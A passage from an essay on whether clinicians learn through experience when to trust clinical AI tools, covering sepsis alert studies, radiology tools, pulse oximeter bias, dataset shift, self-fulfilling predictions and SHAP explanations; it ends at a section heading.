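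Testing is a bigger obstacle for a small hospital. Duke's project took about 8,000 staff hours, and although a purchased tool takes less work, someone still has to collect outcomes and compare them with the alerts. A hospital without analysts can tell its staff only how the tool performed elsewhere, which may not match how it performs locally. The second Epic model's alerts were correct twice as often in Oregon as in Michigan.

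## Whether using a tool teaches clinicians when to trust it

A hospital without analysts has to rely on its staff to learn from experience when a tool is right. Better-equipped hospitals do too, because someone still has to decide what to do about each alert. Most people who use a tool for months form a firm opinion of it, but that opinion may be wrong. A nurse who believes every alert or ignores every alert has not learned when to trust the tool.

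### When experience leads to skill

The psychologist Gary Klein spent much of his career studying fire commanders and others who make good decisions quickly, and came to admire their intuition. Daniel Kahneman had the opposite experience when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, and went on feeling sure even after results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out to map their disagreements and found few.

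They agree that experience produces sound intuition only under two conditions. The environment must offer cues that reliably go with what happens next, even if the expert cannot name them, and the person must have a chance to learn those cues through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Such an environment can still be uncertain. Poker players become skilled although they lose many hands, but nobody becomes skilled at predicting the price of a single share.

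In one of their examples, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers went through particular cases with them and identified the cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. These nurses had seen many sick babies, and they presumably soon learned from the blood tests whether they had been right.

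Confidence is a poor sign that someone has this kind of skill. Kahneman and Klein point out that people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy or repetitive. This tendency makes it easier for a nurse reading a chart to count the same evidence twice.

Feedback can also mislead clinicians. A physician in the early twentieth century often sensed that patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Sepsis alerts can mislead in a milder way. If an alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient recovers, the alert looks correct even if the patient never had sepsis.

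To learn when to trust a tool, clinicians have to learn what errors it makes, in addition to knowing the disease. They can do this only if the errors follow a pattern they can see and they soon find out which outputs were wrong. Software that outlines healthy organs on a scan before radiotherapy comes close to meeting both conditions, because a clinician can often see at once where the outline is wrong. A score for the risk that breast cancer will return falls far short, because it may take years to find out whether the cancer returns.

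Sepsis alerts are an intermediate case. Patients get worse within hours or days, but the diagnosis is slow and often disputed, and the nurse who phoned about an alert may have gone home before anyone knows whether the patient had sepsis. When the tool misses a patient, the user may never find out.

Tools also tend to be most useful on the tasks where people find it hardest to learn to judge them. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgements with statistical or mechanical ones, mostly in psychology and medicine. The mechanical method did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no clear difference in 65. Algorithms have the greatest advantage where cues are weak and noisy, which is also where people learn least from experience. Staff may still be able to learn when a tool goes wrong, because its errors can follow simpler patterns than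 the disease does. At Duke, for example, false alarms were linked to chronic lung disease.

### Learning errors in a game

Even without an explanation, people can learn when a model makes errors if the conditions are good enough. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) hired online workers to play a game labelling objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The correct labels were random, so players could improve only by learning when Marvin was wrong, for instance whenever the object was a blue square.

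Marvin was right 80% of the time. A player who accepted correct advice earned 4 cents, and one who accepted wrong advice lost 16. Players could also decline the advice and be given the correct answer, which earned nothing. Over 100 objects, a player who always accepted would gain $3.20 and lose $3.20, while one who knew exactly when Marvin failed would earn $3.20.

Players' scores rose as they learned, then levelled off. In a fuller version of the study, Bansal's team found that people learned more easily when the AI's errors depended on few features and followed a strict rule.

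The game gave players better conditions for learning when to trust the tool than a ward could. They saw the result after every decision and had 75 rounds before anything changed. A nurse at Duke who saw three or four red cards per shift would need about 21 shifts to see 75. For most of those cards, the nurse also wouldn't find out promptly whether the card was correct.

### TREWS and its starred factors

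Interviews with users of another sepsis tool seem at first to show that practice can replace explanation. The tool, TREWS, is a warning system from Johns Hopkins University and the company Bayesian Health. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. All of them had used TREWS for at least six months.

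Being unable to follow the model's calculations did not stop clinicians from using TREWS, although the researchers had expected it to make them hesitate. None fully understood the machine learning, and most could not say how TREWS differed from the hospital's previous alert, which used simple rules. Some wrongly thought that TREWS also just checked measurements against fixed thresholds. The clinicians did not think that knowing the model's logic for a particular patient would change their decisions.

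The clinicians had come to trust TREWS partly by watching what it did with different kinds of patients, and partly because a colleague or head of department had recommended it or they had read how the developers tested it. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled the physician's own.

However, TREWS did give reasons for its alerts. Its screen listed the measurements the model used, with the patient's values, and starred the most important. To choose which to star, the developers replaced each value with the average for all patients and calculated how much the predicted risk changed. This is a post-hoc explanation, although a brief one.

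Accounts conflict on how much the tool's explanations mattered. Henry and colleagues report that clinicians had little time to explore such features. But in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, Smith quotes Kathleen Blake, an adviser at the American Medical Association, who said the researchers attributed the tool's adoption to telling users what had triggered an alert. A list of factors may reassure people who barely read it. The interviews cannot show what the same clinicians would have done with a score alone.

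In response to clinicians' feedback, the developers also set TREWS to raise an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, so a doctor at the bedside could usually verify that something was wrong. This probably made it easier to learn from alerts, but it gave up some of the early warning. Duke's nurses phoned about patients whose vital signs were stable, which left doctors with less to verify.

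It is harder to tell whether the clinicians trusted the right alerts. Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians recorded an assessment of 89% of them and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those, or about 10,700 alerts. Smith reports that researchers later identified 9,805 cases of sepsis, of which the tool had caught 82%, or about 8,000. That leaves roughly 2,600 confirmed alerts with no matching case. Some patients may have had more than one alert, and the researchers' definition of sepsis may have missed real cases. But clinicians may also have agreed with some mistaken alerts, which would have increased their trust in the tool.

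Clinicians told Henry and colleagues what might persuade them to act on an alert before symptoms appeared. One suggestion was the experience of dismissing an alert and later seeing the patient diagnosed with sepsis. A doctor would remember that case, but she would be much less likely to remember the alerts she had rightly dismissed, because nothing happened afterwards. The experience would therefore teach her to trust the tool more often, but it wouldn't help her tell which alerts to trust.

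The people who agreed to interviews may also have liked TREWS more than their colleagues did. The research group included the tool's developers, and the paper lists Bayesian Health as an affiliation. Henry and colleagues warn that such a positive reception may not be typical.

### A score that reflects nurses' worries

Users of a second tool, CONCERN, had learned less from experience. It predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate by detecting signs of worry in nurses' record-keeping, since nurses who are worried about a patient tend to take vital signs more often and write more notes. It shows each patient's risk as a green, yellow or red circle.

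Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant at two Mass General Brigham hospitals. They began recruiting in December 2020, and participants had used the CONCERN system for one to six months. Some had never come to understand it, and a few were frustrated that nobody had taught them. The pandemic had limited training and left staff with little time, so a longer trial in calmer conditions might have gone better.

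Participants judged CONCERN's accuracy mainly by whether it agreed with them. Their trust fell when a patient who worried them had a green circle, and rose when the colour matched their own impression. This is understandable, but it favours output that confirms what clinicians already think. The tool's most valuable alerts would be correct ones about patients nobody was worried about, and those would look like mistakes at first.

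The method is especially weak for CONCERN. A worried nurse who checks a patient more often can raise the score herself, and may then take the red circle as independent support for her worry. Some nurses had changed how they kept records, or said they would, so that the score would match their impression. This makes the score more likely to agree with the nurse without improving the prediction. The developers had also trained the model on records that nurses wrote for purposes other than influencing the score.

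CONCERN also gave clinicians some explanation of its scores, so it isn't a pure case of learning from practice. Clicking on the circle showed five kinds of evidence behind the score and how much each had contributed. Some of the most useful knowledge in the interviews depended on this sort of information. One nurse doubted that the frequency of notes could predict deterioration, because she wrote one note at the end of every shift whether or not anything had happened. A physician recognized that a yellow circle was probably a false alarm because the patient needed a lot of paperwork for other reasons.

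The physician and the nurse both drew on their knowledge of how the ward worked, but they could apply it to the tool only because they knew what the tool counted. If the tool had shown only a colour, the physician would have seen a false alarm without knowing which other patients might cause one. For the nurse, as for the judges who use COMPAS, a list of inputs may have been enough.

### Three radiology departments

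Radiologists at another American hospital had much less information for judging when to trust their opaque tools. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists in three departments, each of which used a tool that gave no reasons for its results. The researchers began in January 2019, observed the work for more than 500 hours over ten months, recorded over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. The radiologists made up their own minds before looking at the tool's result, which usually differed from theirs.

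The department that looked for lung cancer was the only one that regularly used the results in its decisions. Its tool circled possible nodules, small spots that may be cancer, on detailed CT scans. When it circled something a radiologist had not noticed, the radiologist zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call these checks interrogation practices. One radiologist accepted two of three unexpected circles and rejected the third. Another realized that two circles marked bits of bone.

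The breast cancer department had used its tool for years but mostly ignored it. Each radiologist examined over 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes per patient. The tool marked many harmless spots, and a radiologist could not see why it had marked some calcifications but not others that looked identical. One said that checking its marks was "just another step for me to do".

In the third department, radiologists estimated the maturity of children's bones from hand X-rays. They compared each X-ray with a textbook that had one image for each year of age, while the tool gave estimates to the month, such as 11 years and 8 months. One radiologist thought a boy's bones were between 8 and 9 years old, and the tool put them closer to 10. She compared the same X-ray with the textbook again, learned nothing new, and kept her estimate.

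Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons why only the lung department made use of its tool. Its radiologists thought the tool detected things they missed, and so reduced their uncertainty. They were under pressure too, but could spend extra time on a result. And a CT scan gave them much more to examine than a single X-ray did. The last reason seems especially important for practice in general, because years of experience with a tool are of limited use if the clinician has no other evidence to compare its results with.

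The lung radiologists' behaviour looks better than their colleagues', but nobody knows whether it was more accurate, because the researchers did not have patients' long-term outcomes. Ignoring the breast tool's extra marks was sensible if nearly all of them were false. When the lung tool circled a spot, the same radiologists who had passed over it looked again, so their second look was a fresh judgement but did not prove whether the tool was right.

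The study also describes how easily radiologists could draw the wrong lesson. One noticed that the breast tool had not marked a spot that had worried a colleague the week before, and remarked that it "didn't even mark the lesion". After further images, she recorded the spot as benign, so by her own final judgement the tool had been right not to mark it. Such cases were not unusual, so some radiologists may have counted correct results against the tool.

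Lebovitz and colleagues state that interrogation practices do not replace explanations. They note that the bone tool could have shown a map of the image areas behind each result, but the hospital had not installed this feature. One radiologist wanted to know whether the tool was using the wrist bones, which she gave less weight. A map might have shown her that, but it could not have shown whether the tool was right to use them.

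### When the tool changes

An update to a tool can suddenly make what staff have learned about its errors outdated. In a second part of the game, Bansal and colleagues updated Marvin after 75 of the 150 rounds, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors. If Marvin had failed on all blue squares, it might now fail only on small blue squares. These players did better than before. For others, the update removed some errors but introduced new ones, and they did worse than players whose Marvin never improved. They eventually recovered as they learned the new pattern.

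For example, suppose a player has learned to decline Marvin's advice on the 20 blue squares in every 100 objects, and earns $3.20 by accepting it on the other 80. After the update, Marvin gets all the blue squares right but makes 15 errors among the other 80. If she keeps her old habit, she gains 4 cents on each of 65 objects and loses 16 cents on each of 15, which leaves her with 20 cents. In this example, which is close to the worst case, she loses almost all her earnings even though Marvin has become more accurate.

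Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

In the example, the compatibility score is 65 out of 80, or 0.81. They then tested real data, including records used to predict which patients would die in hospital, by training one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. With logistic regression, the score for ranking patients by risk rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but compatibility was only 0.40. With a small neural network, the ranking score rose from 0.71 to 0.84 and compatibility was 0.76. Few hospitals would replace a model trained on so little data, so ordinary updates are probably less disruptive. But logistic regression, which is interpretable, was less compatible here than the opaque neural network, so choosing an interpretable model does not by itself protect what staff have learned.

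Developers can reduce the damage by adding a penalty when they train the new version:

total penalty = ordinary penalty for errors + λ × penalty for errors on cases the old version got right

A larger λ makes the new version keep more of the old one's correct answers. In the tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but further gains reduced accuracy more. Bansal and colleagues also think explanations could help users understand how a model has changed. A hospital could give staff some of that understanding without explaining the model, by running both versions on the same recent patients and telling staff which groups the new one gets wrong.

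American rules offer some protection, because a vendor needs approval before changing a clinical AI system already on the market, but updates still happen. The vendor of the breast cancer tool that Lebovitz and colleagues studied had improved it several times since the hospital bought it. The radiologists' low opinion of the tool came from years of use, so it may have been based partly on versions that had since been replaced.

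### New staff and fading skills

Clinicians who learn a tool's errors through practice also take that knowledge with them when they leave. Participants in the CONCERN study expected to rely more on such a tool when they were on night duty with patients they didn't know, or when they were new to the job. One nurse mentioned July, when new doctors start work in American hospitals. If so, the people most inclined to rely on a tool are those who have had the least time to learn its errors.

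Hospitals can pass on some of this knowledge if they work at it. After researchers identified the cues that the neonatal nurses used, they confirmed them with nurses at another hospital and wrote a training programme. A hospital could question experienced users of a tool in the same way, case by case. It would have to test what they said, since staff at Duke had passed on false beliefs about their model too. It would also have to repeat the exercise after an important update, because updates can change how a tool behaves, whereas the signs of illness in babies stay the same.

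Experienced staff may also become less careful. Cancer care staff interviewed for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (April 2026) did not see missing explanations as a serious obstacle when AI helped them read images, and they were more accepting of a tool after it had worked well. Interviewees also described overreliance and less critical review of the results. One of the TREWS users similarly feared that colleagues would follow a tool's instructions and stop assessing patients, and said they had seen this happen.

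*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides some quantitative evidence for this worry. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

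The drop is worrying but may have other causes. The researchers did not randomize the doctors' exposure to AI, and the patients or the workload may have changed over the same months. The study also measured how well doctors worked without the tool, not how well they knew when to trust it. But the two are connected, because the radiologists and the users of CONCERN judged their tools against their own assessment of the patient. If using a tool weakens their ability to make that assessment, they become worse at noticing the tool's mistakes as they gain experience with it.

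### Sepsis Watch at another hospital

The Sepsis Watch model itself has performed fairly well in another health system. Riahi, Yazdani and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, summarize a study by Valan and others that tested it on records of 205,005 visits by 101,584 patients to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system. The model scored between 0.906 and 0.960 for ranking patients by risk, with little variation between ethnic groups. Riahi and colleagues add that prospective studies are still needed to show whether it would help patients there.

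However, the test evaluated the model, not what Duke's nurses had learned to do with it. Ranking scores don't show what share of alerts would be correct at Summa. They also don't show whether nurses there would have time to read charts, whether physicians would take their calls, or whether anyone would tell them how the patients fared.

Some of what staff learned at Duke would probably transfer. The written notes would still be useful as separate evidence if the model did not read them, and a call just before a shift change would probably be unwelcome anywhere. But a nurse at Summa could not assume that flare-ups of lung disease caused as many false alarms there as they seemed to at Duke. Her hospital would have to compare its own alerts and diagnoses to find out.

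## Whether clinical practice catches a tool's errors

Staff can learn from a tool's mistake only if they find out about it. False alarms are easiest to notice when a doctor can soon examine the patient and find nothing wrong. Missed cases are harder to notice because the tool gives no alert. If a tool makes more errors in one group of patients, a nurse who sees only a few of them a month may put those errors down to chance. A gradual decline in accuracy is also hard to notice because there is no sudden change. When a prediction changes a patient's treatment, the treatment can alter the outcome, and the records may then make a wrong prediction look right.

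### Two versions of the Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of American hospitals were using the first Epic Sepsis Model before anyone outside the company had tested it adequately. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. Its AUC, a measure of how well it ranked patients by risk, was only 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which about 12% involved sepsis.

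A doctor who answered eight of the sepsis model's alerts and found one septic patient would know that most of the alerts were false. The cases the model missed were much harder to notice, because a doctor who diagnoses sepsis herself has little reason to check whether the model had flagged the patient, and if she does check, she learns about only one case. Someone had to list all the septic patients and look up their earlier scores to discover that the model had missed two-thirds of them.

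Even the correct alerts could make the model look more useful than it was. Of the 843 septic patients it flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. Doctors had probably already suspected sepsis in many of the others, and an alert that confirms a suspicion doesn't help the patient much.

Epic disputed the results. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. But the model would have missed even more cases at that threshold. Epic had also defined sepsis by billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but thought its definition of sepsis was too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or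 patients.

The second version clearly outperformed the first in a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues of 227,091 visits at four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 for ranking patients by risk, while the first scored between 0.65 and 0.84. When the researchers set both to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the second version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first. Each hospital had adjusted the second version to its own past patients, so a hospital that skips this step may get worse results.

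These percentages count each patient once, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and staff receive the alerts one at a time. A nurse would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* compares counting by patient with counting by alert, using 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Of the patients flagged, 14.5% developed sepsis, but only about 4% of individual alerts came within eight hours of it, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

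Hospitals often deal with this by muting a patient's alerts for some hours after the first. In the Boston data, muting them for eight hours reduced the model's ranking score, counted alert by alert, from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm first. Muting after that alarm spares staff some annoyance, but it also suppresses the later, correct alert, and staff cannot see that they missed it.

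Researchers can overlook misses too. In the four-system study, a patient counted as septic only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whom both the model and the doctors missed did not count as a miss. The study also left out patients who became septic in their first hour before a blood count was available, since the model cannot score them reliably. At Michigan, these excluded patients made up 30% of all septic patients.

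### How many alerts it takes to notice a decline

Suppose that a tool's positive predictive value falls from 20%, the figure at Duke, to 10%. Somebody who counts correct alerts wants to detect the fall without being misled by chance. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of announcing a fall that has not happened, and to require an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting one that has. The number of alerts needed, all with known outcomes, is then:

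n = [(1.645 × √(0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 × √(0.1 × 0.9)) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)]² ≈ 83

The figures 1.645 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. Out of 83 alerts, the counter would expect about 17 to be correct if nothing had changed and about 8 if the value had halved, and would report a fall on finding 10 or fewer correct alerts. The table gives the time needed to detect this fall and a smaller one.

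| Fall in positive predictive value | Alerts needed | One nurse, one alert a shift | A team pooling seven alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10%, all patients | 83 | 83 shifts | 12 days |
| 20% to 15%, all patients | 368 | 368 shifts | 53 days |
| 20% to 10%, only in a group with a tenth of the alerts | 83 from that group | 830 shifts | about four months |

At three shifts a week, 83 shifts would take more than six months, and the nurse would have to learn and remember what happened to every patient. Her impressions over a shorter period would be almost worthless. In ten shifts, she would expect two correct alerts before the tool's performance fell and one afterward, but even if the tool had not changed, she would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing at most one. A nurse at Duke, who saw more alerts per shift, would need about 24 shifts.

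Pooling shortens the wait from months to days and makes it possible to detect faults in smaller groups, but someone has to examine those groups separately. If the value halves for a tenth of the alerts, the overall figure drops only from 20% to 19%, and a team watching that figure alone would need nearly four years to detect the change. However, a team that tests ten groups at once has a 40% chance of at least one false warning even if nothing is wrong.

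A clinician's suspicion reduces that risk. An analyst who knew of the Duke physician's complaint about lung disease could have tested that one group instead of ten.

A team that pools only alerts will not find the cases the tool missed. It needs a list of the patients who turned out to have the condition, including those the tool never flagged. In the Boston data, the model missed 35 of the 54 septic patients under 34 at the threshold Epic recommended for a first evaluation. These patients were spread over three hospitals and eleven weeks, so few clinicians can have seen more than one or two of them. The model's false alarms were far more obvious. It flagged about a third of the patients over 69 who did not have sepsis, and anyone caring for elderly patients would soon have noticed.

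### The pulse oximeter

Pulse oximeters' larger errors in Black patients went unnoticed for decades, although doctors and nurses use the devices constantly and engineers understand them well. The devices compare how much red and infrared light the blood absorbs, which depends on how much oxygen it carries. Manufacturers use measurements from volunteers to convert the result into a percentage.

In spring 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital in Ann Arbor took in COVID-19 patients from overflowing hospitals in Detroit. Practical Patient Care, a trade magazine, reports that 78% of Detroit's population is Black, compared with 7% of Ann Arbor's. Michael Sjoding, an intensive-care doctor, and his colleagues began to see patients with normal oximeter readings whose arterial blood samples, also taken "just by chance", showed far less oxygen.

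The doctors then compared oximeter readings with arterial tests in patients' records. Their article for the University of Michigan School of Public Health, *Black People Are Three Times More Likely to Experience Pulse Oximeter Errors*, reports that up to one in ten readings in Black patients are inaccurate. The errors that were three times as common in Black patients were the dangerous kind, in which the oximeter misses low oxygen. If the rates were one in ten for Black patients and one in thirty for white patients, a doctor would need about 170 paired tests from each group to establish the difference by the standard used in the sepsis example. Sjoding told Vinson, in *U-M research uncovers bias in medical devices, driving FDA action*, that his team could not have done the research without the university's system for quickly analysing patient data.

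Clinicians did find the error, but finding it took an unusual number of Black patients, arterial samples to compare with the oximeter readings, and doctors who knew how to study a suspected error. The error is usually hard to discover because doctors take arterial samples when something worries them, and a normal oximeter reading reassures them.

Earlier warnings had not been enough. As Sulaiman (2026) notes in *The pulse oximeter problem*, researchers documented the flaw in the 1990s, but it was then largely forgotten. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* describes a 2005 experiment in which some oximeters overestimated oxygen levels in healthy volunteers with dark skin. Hospitals could also have checked their own data. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* later found the same disparity in American veterans' hospital records from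 2013 to 2019, most of which existed before the pandemic began.

Understanding the physics did not prevent the problem because physics alone doesn't show how large the error will be. An engineer can work out that skin pigment might interfere with the light, but somebody has to test a particular device on enough Black patients to learn how often it will miss low oxygen in them. According to the Masimo study, Sjoding's team may have understated the accuracy of the better devices by pooling devices from several makers. That is a reason to test each device separately rather than rely on a general account of how oximeters work.

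It is less certain how much harm the errors did. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concludes that hidden low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients than in white patients, but finds only suggestive evidence that it leads to worse treatment for Black patients.

### When patients, equipment or habits change

The pandemic exposed a different error at the same hospital. In April 2020, Michigan's committee on clinical AI decided to switch off the Epic Sepsis Model because it was producing spurious alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the committee, explain in their letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that COVID-19 had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

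This sudden flood of false alarms was dataset shift in its most visible form. The hospital had kept using the model despite its more serious failing, which was that it missed 67% of cases in 2018 and 2019. Michigan must also have switched it on again later, since Wong and colleagues report that all four of their sites relied on the first version for alerts until they installed the second. The hospital may have had good reasons for this, such as a better threshold, but false alarms seem to have done more than missed cases to get the model turned off.

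Most shifts are less dramatic. Finlayson and colleagues mention a model for predicting hip fractures that depended on which scanner and technician had produced the X-ray. Surgeons' ink marks on the skin can cause software to misclassify skin lesions. Even a routine update to a hospital's record system can change what a variable means without changing its name, so the model receives the wrong input. When insurers changed how they paid hospitals for sepsis, doctors recorded the diagnosis more often.

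Finlayson and colleagues divide the job of noticing such changes between frontline staff and a governance committee. Staff are well placed to notice that the ward has a new form, that a group of patients is unusual, or that a model's output makes less sense in the clinic than it did on the ward. The committee should track software updates, monitor the model's inputs and accuracy, and run the model silently before extending it to a new setting. The committee should also make reporting easy and tell staff what it did about their concerns, because people who hear nothing back will probably stop reporting.

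Clinicians are asked to watch for predictions that conflict with their own judgement and for recent changes in their own practice. Comparing predictions with their judgement works well when a tool fails abruptly, but it is less reliable when the tool fails slowly, because staff get used to a tool that is slightly worse each month. Watching for changes in practice requires staff to know which changes matter. For example, a model may treat a lactate test as a sign of clinical suspicion. If the hospital starts measuring lactate in every emergency patient, the model's scores may rise for no good reason, but a nurse can raise the alarm only if she knows that the model takes these tests into account.

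Catching a gradual decline is therefore mostly the committee's job. At Duke's rate of alerts, it could detect a fall from 20% to 15% in about eight weeks. But according to *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated once they are in use.

### Predictions that change the treatment

All of these counts rely on patients' outcomes to show whether the predictions were right. This doesn't work when staff act on a prediction, because their actions can change the outcome and make a correct prediction look wrong or an incorrect one look right.

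A good tool can look bad because prompt treatment makes its correct alerts look false. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, warn that this can discourage staff from using a model that helps patients. To correct the figure, a hospital would have to add back the events that the alerts prevented:

true positive predictive value = (events observed after alerts + events prevented) ÷ alerts

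If 10 of 100 flagged patients deteriorate and treatment prompted by the alerts saves another 10, the hospital observes a rate of 10%, although 20% would have deteriorated without that treatment. The 83-alert test would then probably lead the hospital to conclude that an unchanged model had declined. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations in which a 16-percentage-point increase in the share of patients treated made the observed value about 65% too low.

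Nobody can observe prevented events, so Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many there were from the known effect of the treatment. In their simulations, this recovers the model's true accuracy. But the method assumes that the hospital has recorded everything that influenced both who received treatment and how they fared, and the hospital can't check that assumption. It could instead withhold alerts for some patients at random, which gives a more reliable answer but becomes hard to justify once staff depend on the tool.

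*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) suggests that preventing the predicted cases could in principle also explain poor results like those of the first Epic model. It probably doesn't explain much of them. Counting prevented cases as caught would raise the model's share of cases caught from 33% to 60% only if its alerts had prevented about 1,700 cases of sepsis at Michigan in under a year, twice as many as it detected.

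The opposite problem, a harmful tool that looks good, is worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It decides to treat only those who a model predicts will live longest. The model bases its predictions on how fast the tumour is growing, and correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit and keeps treating those who do not.

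In a hypothetical example, half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 70% of patients with slow tumours and 50% of those with fast tumours survived six months. Without radiotherapy, survival stays at 70% for slow tumours but falls to 30% for fast ones. Under the new policy, 20 more of every 100 patients with fast tumours therefore die within six months. Meanwhile, the model's score for ranking patients rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. A committee monitoring this score would conclude that the model had improved.

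Doctors would be misled in the same way. They would see patients with a poor prognosis die early, as predicted, and would trust the model more with experience. Doctors would expect these deaths, whereas the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk would at least have led to surprising deaths if a hospital had used it.

The hospital could notice a discrepancy by comparing predicted with actual survival, since the model predicted that 50% of patients with fast tumours would survive and only 30% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model whose predicted risks match the outcomes both before and after a hospital adopts it has made no useful difference to treatment. Either it changed nobody's treatment, or it changed treatment only where the change did not affect outcomes. Their proof covers a simple case, in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one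 and the model adds a single yes-or-no fact about the patient, but the warning probably applies more widely.

The usual response to such a mismatch is to update the model, which can make the error worse. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hospital that reserves a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine, and they die. When the developers retrain the model on the new records, it predicts a 0% chance. Adding records from more hospitals that follow the same rule would only make the prediction look more certain.

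In ordinary practice, the only evidence against such a prediction comes from doctors who ignore it and treat the patient anyway. These cases will be few, and colleagues can easily attribute a patient's survival to luck or unusual fitness. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly assigns clinicians to work with or without the model and compares their patients' outcomes. This measures whether patients do better when clinicians have the model, which neither the model's accuracy nor the clinicians' confidence in it can establish.

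## Whether model explanations do the job better

Clinicians who rely on practice-based understanding miss many of a tool's errors, but this favors model explanations only if they help clinicians catch more. For opaque tools, the comparison is with the explanations available today, which are mostly lists of influential inputs, heat maps and, more recently, reasons that a language model writes with its answer.

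### Dividing a score among its inputs

SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In *Development and validation of a machine learning model*, which describes a sepsis model in hospital use, the players are the model's inputs and the payoff is its prediction.

Suppose that a sepsis model uses only lactate and heart rate. The average patient's risk is 5%, and this patient's is 35%. The software runs the model with different inputs hidden:

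- With both hidden, the model predicts 5%.
- With only lactate visible, it predicts 15%.
- With only heart rate visible, it predicts 10%.
- With both visible, it predicts 35%.

Lactate adds 10 percentage points if the software reveals it first and 25 if it reveals it second, so its average contribution is 17.5. Heart rate adds 5 or 20, for an average of 12.5. The two contributions make up the 30 points between this patient and the average one. For a model with n inputs, the general rule is:

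contribution of input i = sum, over every set S of the other inputs, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [prediction with S and i − prediction with S alone]

Here |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and the first bracket gives equal weight to every order of revealing the inputs. A model with 24 inputs, like the one in *Intelligent Prediction Platform for Sepsis Risk Based on Real-Time Dynamic Temporal Features*, has about 8.4 million such sets for each input, so developers use shortcuts. Most models also cannot run with an input missing, so the software usually fills the gap with values from other patients. This can produce combinations that rarely occur in real patients.

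The result doesn't show how the inputs work together. In the example, half of the 30 points arise only because lactate and heart rate are both high. If a nurse finds that the heart rate reading was wrong, she might subtract its 12.5 points and conclude that the risk is 22.5%, but the model's estimate without the heart rate is 15%. SHAP values are also not evidence of causes, as *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* warns, so a large contribution doesn't mean that treating the abnormality would lower the patient's risk.

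### Colouring an image

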